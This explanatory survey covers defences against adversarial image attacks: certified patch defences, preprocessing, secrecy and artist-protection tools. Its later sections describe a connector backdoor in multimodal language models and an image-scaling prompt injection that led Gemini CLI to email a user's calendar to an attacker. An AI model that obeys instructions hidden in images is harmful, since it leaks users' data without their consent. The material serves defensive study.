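*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the added noise, so the denoised images differ from the classifier's training images. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors set a new record for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The guarantee is still for $\ell_2$ perturbations, so it has the same difficulty with stickers.

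### When the rotation is the attack

Smoothing can also certify a classifier against changes in light or angle. In *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), the defender applies random amounts of a transformation instead of adding noise to each pixel. The formula for the radius stays the same for brightness. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the top class wins 99% of the votes, no brightness shift smaller than about 0.47 can change the answer.

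Shifting every value by 0.47 has an $\ell_2$ size of about 180, far larger than any radius in the table. The proof can cover such a large change because the attacker has only one number to choose, whereas ordinary smoothing has to cover every combination of changes to 150,528 values.

Rotation is harder to certify than brightness. Brightening a picture twice is the same as brightening it once by the total, but rotating it by 10 degrees and then by 20 doesn't give exactly the same picture as rotating it by 30, because each rotation moves pixels off the grid and the software has to blend and round them. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) developed ways to limit this error. Li and colleagues sample many angles and calculate how much the picture could differ between them. They certified 70.0% of ImageNet pictures for brightness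 changes of up to 40%, but only 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

These certificates treat the transformation as the attack. They cover an attacker who rotates or dims an ordinary picture, but not one who also paints the object. The attacker who made the 3D-printed turtle chose its texture but not the angle it was photographed from. A rotation certificate for a photograph of that turtle could even guarantee the answer "rifle", because it proves only that the answer stays the same when the photograph is rotated, and EOT had optimised the texture to keep the answer stable.

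Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly instead of counting votes. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a project of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, applies it to small rotations, shifts and changes of scale or shape, and reports more precise results than earlier methods. The guarantees can still be very limited. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested a network that indicates to pilots whether a runway is visible. The method could certify only 16% of pictures for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree, though the network had not been trained to be robust.

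### Covering the sticker

A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, so a defender can try to hide it. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, assume that the attacker controls one square of at most a known size, anywhere in the picture and with any content. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 2% of a 224 by 224 picture, their standard setting uses 36 blank masks of 64 by 64 pixels. The masks overlap so that at least one always covers the whole patch. The defence then works in two rounds:

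1. Put each mask on the picture in turn and classify the results. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Leave it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify again. If all the answers agree with the first mask's answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

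The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose it does so for a photograph of a turtle, and an attacker adds a sticker to make the classifier label it "rifle". Some mask $M$ covers the whole sticker. The attacked picture with $M$ on it is identical to the clean picture with $M$ on it, so the classifier labels it "turtle".

This rules out a wrong answer at each step. In the first round, the answers can't all be "rifle", because $M$ gives "turtle". If "rifle" is a minority answer, adding $M$ as the second mask hides the sticker and changes the answer to "turtle", so "rifle" fails the test. If "rifle" is the majority answer, "turtle" is in the minority and passes, because with $M$ in place every second mask also gives "turtle". The defence therefore returns "turtle" even if 35 first-round masks give "rifle" and only one gives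 "turtle".

The proof holds even if the attacker knows all the masks and the network's weights, and neither EOT nor BPDA can defeat it. It also suits physical attacks because it doesn't depend on the patch's content. Printing errors, coloured light and camera noise make no difference as long as the sticker's effect stays within the assumed square. Blur and compression can spread that effect a few pixels beyond the sticker's edge, so the defender should add a margin to the square.

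With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Certified accuracy depended on what the attacker could use:

| Attacker's patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
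| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two figures come from a sample of 500 pictures. On that sample, the defence certified 68.2% of pictures against one square covering 1% of the picture, and 63.2% against one covering 2%. Splitting the same area into two stickers therefore lowered the certified share by 17 percentage points. Some of the attacks on stop signs used several stickers.

The defence took 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. A faster version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy against a 2% patch was only 44.3%, because the masks had to be larger and hid more of the object.

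### Patch certificates in 2025 and 2026

Traffic signs are difficult for PatchCleanser because its masks can hide the details that distinguish them, such as the digits on speed limits of 30, 50 and 80. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained networks. Training a ResNet-50 on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%. The guarantee covers one square patch occupying 2.4% of the picture. The evaluation ran the network 666 times per sign, and the patches in the attack test were digital.

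The highest recent certified accuracy on ImageNet has a weaker basis. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for a 2% patch, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier method it cites. The defence applies one round of masks, which together cover every patch position six times. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does.

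The paper proves that the masks cover every patch, but not that this voting rule is safe. An attacker could design a patch that leaves a seventh masked picture correctly classified. The correct label would then appear seven times, and the rule would fall back on the majority label, which may be wrong. The 75.5% is therefore not an established lower bound. The single round doesn't necessarily save compute, since the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting, compared with 666 mask pairs for PatchCleanser.

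PatchCleanser's certificate is for a clean test picture with a known label, but a camera in use may photograph an object that already has a sticker on it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the usual masking methods can't certify such a picture if the sticker has changed the undefended network's answer. Their method uses up to four masks at once and guarantees certification both before and after an attack for 38.7% of ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide and 15.6% with one 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certifies 63.5% and 53.4% of clean pictures for these sizes, but no successfully attacked ones.

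MRCert's guarantee still assumes that the attacker has added at most one patch. The two defences that Zhou and colleagues compared with MRCert could not certify any picture against two patches as large as 48 by 48 pixels.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee so that they can certify more images. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, guarantee an alarm when a patch would cause a wrong answer, but don't recover the correct label. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can then trigger the alarm, which is a serious problem for a car without a human driver to take over.

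The proofs for these masking methods don't apply to a pattern painted over a whole object, such as the turtle or a camouflaged car, because a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the object.

These results also cover classifiers that give one label per picture, not the detectors that cars use. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified patch defences to pictures with several labels, but a list of labels doesn't show where the objects are. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) cites an earlier method, median smoothing, that does certify object detectors, but against small changes in pixel values rather than stickers.

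## When does transforming the input help without a proof, and when does it do harm?

Without a certificate, the value of a transformation depends largely on whether the attacker or the defender chooses last. An attacker who knows the deployed preprocessor can fit the perturbation to it. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can pick a transformation that breaks the attack.

Suppose a defender can use either JPEG compression or blur, and the attack succeeds at these (invented) rates:

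| Perturbation made for | Defender uses JPEG | Defender uses blur |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG only | 90% | 10% |
| Blur only | 10% | 90% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

If only the first two perturbations exist, an attacker who moves last succeeds 90% of the time and one who moves first only 10%. If both sides choose at random without knowing the other's choice, the rate is 50%. In general, if $s(\delta, g)$ is the success rate of perturbation $\delta$ against transformation $g$, then

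$$\max_\delta \min_g s(\delta,g) \;\leq\; \min_g \max_\delta s(\delta,g)$$

The left side is the attacker's success rate when the defender moves last, and the right side is the rate when the attacker moves last, so neither side does worse by moving last. The third perturbation is the kind that Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) searches for. It succeeds at least 80% of the time in either order, and the order changes its success rate by only ten percentage points. A transformation therefore helps most when the attacker hasn't prepared for it or can't prepare for it.

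### Attackers who ignore the defence

Xie and colleagues came second in the NIPS 2017 competition with random resizing and padding. Their entry scored 0.924 over 156 attacks, where 1 means labelling every picture correctly. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. Every defence received the same altered pictures, so no attack could target a specific defence.

Other results from the same paper suggest that the attackers' ignorance mattered more than the randomness. In one test, the defence enlarged every picture from 330 to 331 pixels, without any randomness. The Carlini–Wagner attack had cut Inception v3's accuracy to 2.6%, and this resizing restored it to 97.8%. The kind of transformation mattered too. Against the same attack, random changes in brightness restored accuracy to only 34.5%, compared with 96.9% for random resizing and padding, probably because changing the brightness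 leaves the attacker's pattern in the same position.

Newer models show the same difference between ignorant and prepared attackers. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, attacked language models that also accept pictures. In such a model, a small network called a connector passes information from the picture to the language model. The attacker had tampered with the connector beforehand, so that suitably altered pictures made the model produce a chosen phrase. With changes of up to 32 levels out of 255, this worked as follows:

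| Defence | Attacker ignores it | Attacker prepares for it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0% | 82.5% |
| Weak blur | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Stronger blur | 0% | 97.5% |
| 6 bits per colour | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 4 bits per colour | 0% | 99.0% |

The prepared attacker used a smooth approximation of JPEG, ordinary gradients for blur, and the identity function in place of rounding. The tampered connector made the attack easier, so these figures may be too high for an ordinary model. Without a defence, the full attack produced the phrase 99.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for PGD on an untampered connector.

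### Attackers who train a copy

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), against attackers who trained a copy of the model and attacked the copy. The stronger attacker also queried the defended model and trained the copy on its outputs.

On CIFAR-10, every version of BaRT raised accuracy under attack by at least 12 percentage points over an undefended network when the attacker had all the training pictures. Against attackers with fewer pictures, versions with one, four or seven transformations made almost no difference, and the version with ten usually did worse than no defence. Ten transformations had lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than 40 points, to about 48%, which left little to protect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, BaRT helped against every attacker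 with at least a quarter of the training data, but eight transformations lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 21 points.

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points. One of these seven was feature distillation, a specially tuned form of JPEG compression, which gained 13.8 points at best and otherwise did about as well as no defence or worse. The largest gain on CIFAR-10, 66.7 points against one attack, came from Buffer Zones, which puts a different secret transformation in front of each of several classifiers and raises an alarm unless they all agree. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points. Some of the gain may come from the alarms rather than the secrecy, because the alarms leave the attacker with fewer labelled pictures for training a copy of the model.

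### Can the transformation stay secret?

Soon after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the 2018 defences, *Blind Pre-Processing* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed hiding the preprocessor in a chip that works only with a secret key. The attacker would know the network's weights but could not inspect or query the preprocessor. The paper reported 98.3% accuracy on handwritten digits under an attack that had reduced accuracy to 0%.

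They argued that the huge number of possible keys made the preprocessor almost impossible to imitate. But they allowed the attacker to see the training data before and after preprocessing. With enough such pairs, an attacker could train a network to imitate the preprocessor without finding the key. Their attack also took only seven steps.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested secrecy more thoroughly in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a study of Gmail's malware filter. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment, so it can send the file to the right malware scanner. Magika reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. Google had published the weights Gmail was using, which made a white-box attack possible. They found that changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time while keeping the files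 usable. With Gmail's permission, they emailed themselves a malicious PDF with its file extension removed, and Gmail delivered it.

One possible defence was to retrain Magika to read from secret positions, up to a few hundred bytes from the public ones. Changes made for a single stand-in model then transferred much less often. But Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 stand-ins with randomly chosen positions and looked for changes that fooled them on average, which raised the success rate above 90%. This method is EOT applied to reading positions instead of camera angles. An attacker who knows only the range of possible values faces the same problem whether the defender chooses one secret value and keeps it or draws a new one at random each time.

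Unlike fresh random numbers, a fixed secret also has the weakness that an attacker can learn it. The attacker could send files with shifted contents, watch how the system classified them, and narrow down the positions, which would reduce the computing needed to succeed.

Nasr and colleagues then proposed scrambling the bytes with a secret key before classification. They used a single round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten, and trained the classifier on scrambled files. They attacked it using 512 stand-in classifiers, each with a different key. Even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed only 20% of the time, and some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since many random changes can also fool the classifier. Gmail now uses this defence.

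Scrambling probably works because it breaks the condition $g(x) \approx x$, which BPDA relies on when it uses the identity as a stand-in. An attacker probably also needs unrelated changes to the same bytes for different keys, so averaging over keys leaves little change that works for all of them. EOT failed against the four-pixel model with weights $(1,-1,1,-1)$ for a similar reason.

The same property makes the method hard to apply elsewhere, because the classifier has to recognise scrambled data. Accuracy fell sharply with more rounds of AES, even though file types have very distinct patterns. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on harder tasks, which presumably include recognising photographs. The test was also less demanding than the one for secret positions, using 512 stand-ins instead of up to 4,096. Attacks that queried the defended model directly did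 better than transferred ones, and an attacker with the weights and the key could still succeed.

The AES defence only partly meets Kerckhoffs' principle. Its method is public and only the key is secret, but replacing the key means retraining the classifier.

Hiding whether a model has a defence seems to protect it very little. Fenaux and colleagues used results from 181 image models to compare two games. In one, the attacker knows whether the model has a defence, and in the other, neither side knows the other's choice when making its own. The attacker's knowledge lowered accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but only by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

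Wrongly guessing that a model has no defence can make an attack much weaker. On CIFAR-10, one attack lowered the accuracy of defended models by 3.4 points when the attacker's stand-in model had no defence and by 17.2 points when it had one. But an attacker can avoid this mistake by assuming that there is a defence. Secrecy is therefore a useful extra obstacle, but it doesn't replace testing against an attacker who knows about the defence.

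### When the artist moves first

The roles are reversed when artists use adversarial perturbations as a defence against image generators that copy their style. A forger can train a model such as Stable Diffusion a little further on a few of an artist's pictures, then generate new ones in the same style. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth add small perturbations to artwork before the artist publishes it, to disrupt this training. In a survey described in *Glaze* (2023), 92% of artists considered the perturbations small, and artists found that the tool disrupted mimicry.

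In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forger could undo the protection. They trained Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures from each of ten artists, then asked crowdworkers to compare the results with imitations based on unprotected art. The workers would prefer the imitations from protected art about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

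The most effective method added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures and restores detail. For the median artist, workers preferred the resulting imitations more than 40% of the time with each of the three tools. Glaze's makers had claimed that it resisted a similar method that used JPEG compression instead of noise. But this upscaler was trained on noisy pictures, so it could remove noise, while it magnified the marks left by JPEG compression.

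Glaze was weak even without cleaning. With a standard training script that differed slightly from the one its makers had used, crowdworkers preferred the imitations from protected art 30% of the time. The crowdworkers were not artists, and most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. The crowdworkers' opinions still matter, because people without artistic training also buy art.

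Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze 2.0 did not stop their methods. The makers of Glaze replied that the attack's effect varies a lot between styles and artists, and that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions. They acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures than their own first reconstruction of the attack. On the Glaze website, they also call the attack's results against version 1.1 significant and say they used the attack to improve version 2.1. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that researchers have since found significant weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. Artists and others had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

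The artist is at a disadvantage for the same reason as the owner of a preprocessing defence. An artist can't update the perturbation in copies that have already been downloaded. A forger can try several transformations and keep the best result, or wait for a better transformation. The artist could use EOT to prepare for known transformations, but the perturbation must also survive ones that don't exist yet, without spoiling the picture.

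This explains why DiffPure weakened the artists' protection, even though adaptive attackers can often defeat DiffPure when it protects a classifier. The artists' perturbation is already fixed by the time a forger uses DiffPure.

### Costs without protection

A transformation worsens results for ordinary users even if it stops no attacks. In the test by Wang, Bai and colleagues, the filters lowered a standard score for picture caption quality by about 2% to 8%. BaRT reduced performance on CIFAR-10 by much more.

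False confidence in a defence can do more damage than lost accuracy. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. A model's operator could make a similar mistake after seeing JPEG compression reduce an attack's success to 0%, if nobody had tested an attacker who prepared for the compression.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

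Resizing can even create the attack. Many AI systems shrink large pictures before giving them to the model, and an attacker can design a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows written instructions once shrunk. The attacker targets the resizing algorithm and the model reads the resulting text correctly, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights or gradients.

Suppose software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so each new pixel replaces a block of 16. If the old pixels contribute with weights $w_1, \dots, w_{16}$ that add up to 1, the least conspicuous way to change the new pixel by $\Delta$ (in total squared change) is to change old pixel $j$ by

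$$\delta_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k^2}\,\Delta$$

The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour, copies one old pixel and ignores the other 15, so the attacker changes only that pixel and the rest of the block still looks normal. If the algorithm averages all 16 pixels equally, then by the formula the attacker must change each of them by $\Delta$, and the text would be visible at full size too. Bicubic resizing, another common method, gives some pixels more weight than others, which an attacker can also exploit.

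Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks on several products, including Genspark and Google's Gemini web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Assistant. The security company's researchers first sent test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to work out which resizing algorithm each system used. They then hid text in a picture by slightly brightening the pixels in its dark areas that the algorithm weighted most heavily. When the system shrank the picture, the background turned red and the black letters stood out.

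In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, and the hidden instructions made it email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links it to other apps, and the connection's default settings let it act without the user's approval. The user also saw no preview of the shrunken picture. Vertex AI Studio's interface was misleading because it displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

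Besides resizing, the Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) covered audio processing and dithering as ways to deliver hidden instructions. Dithering imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer resizing algorithm, because attackers can adapt to other algorithms too. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, if a system has to transform a picture, showing the user exactly what the model will receive. It considers it more important to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action.
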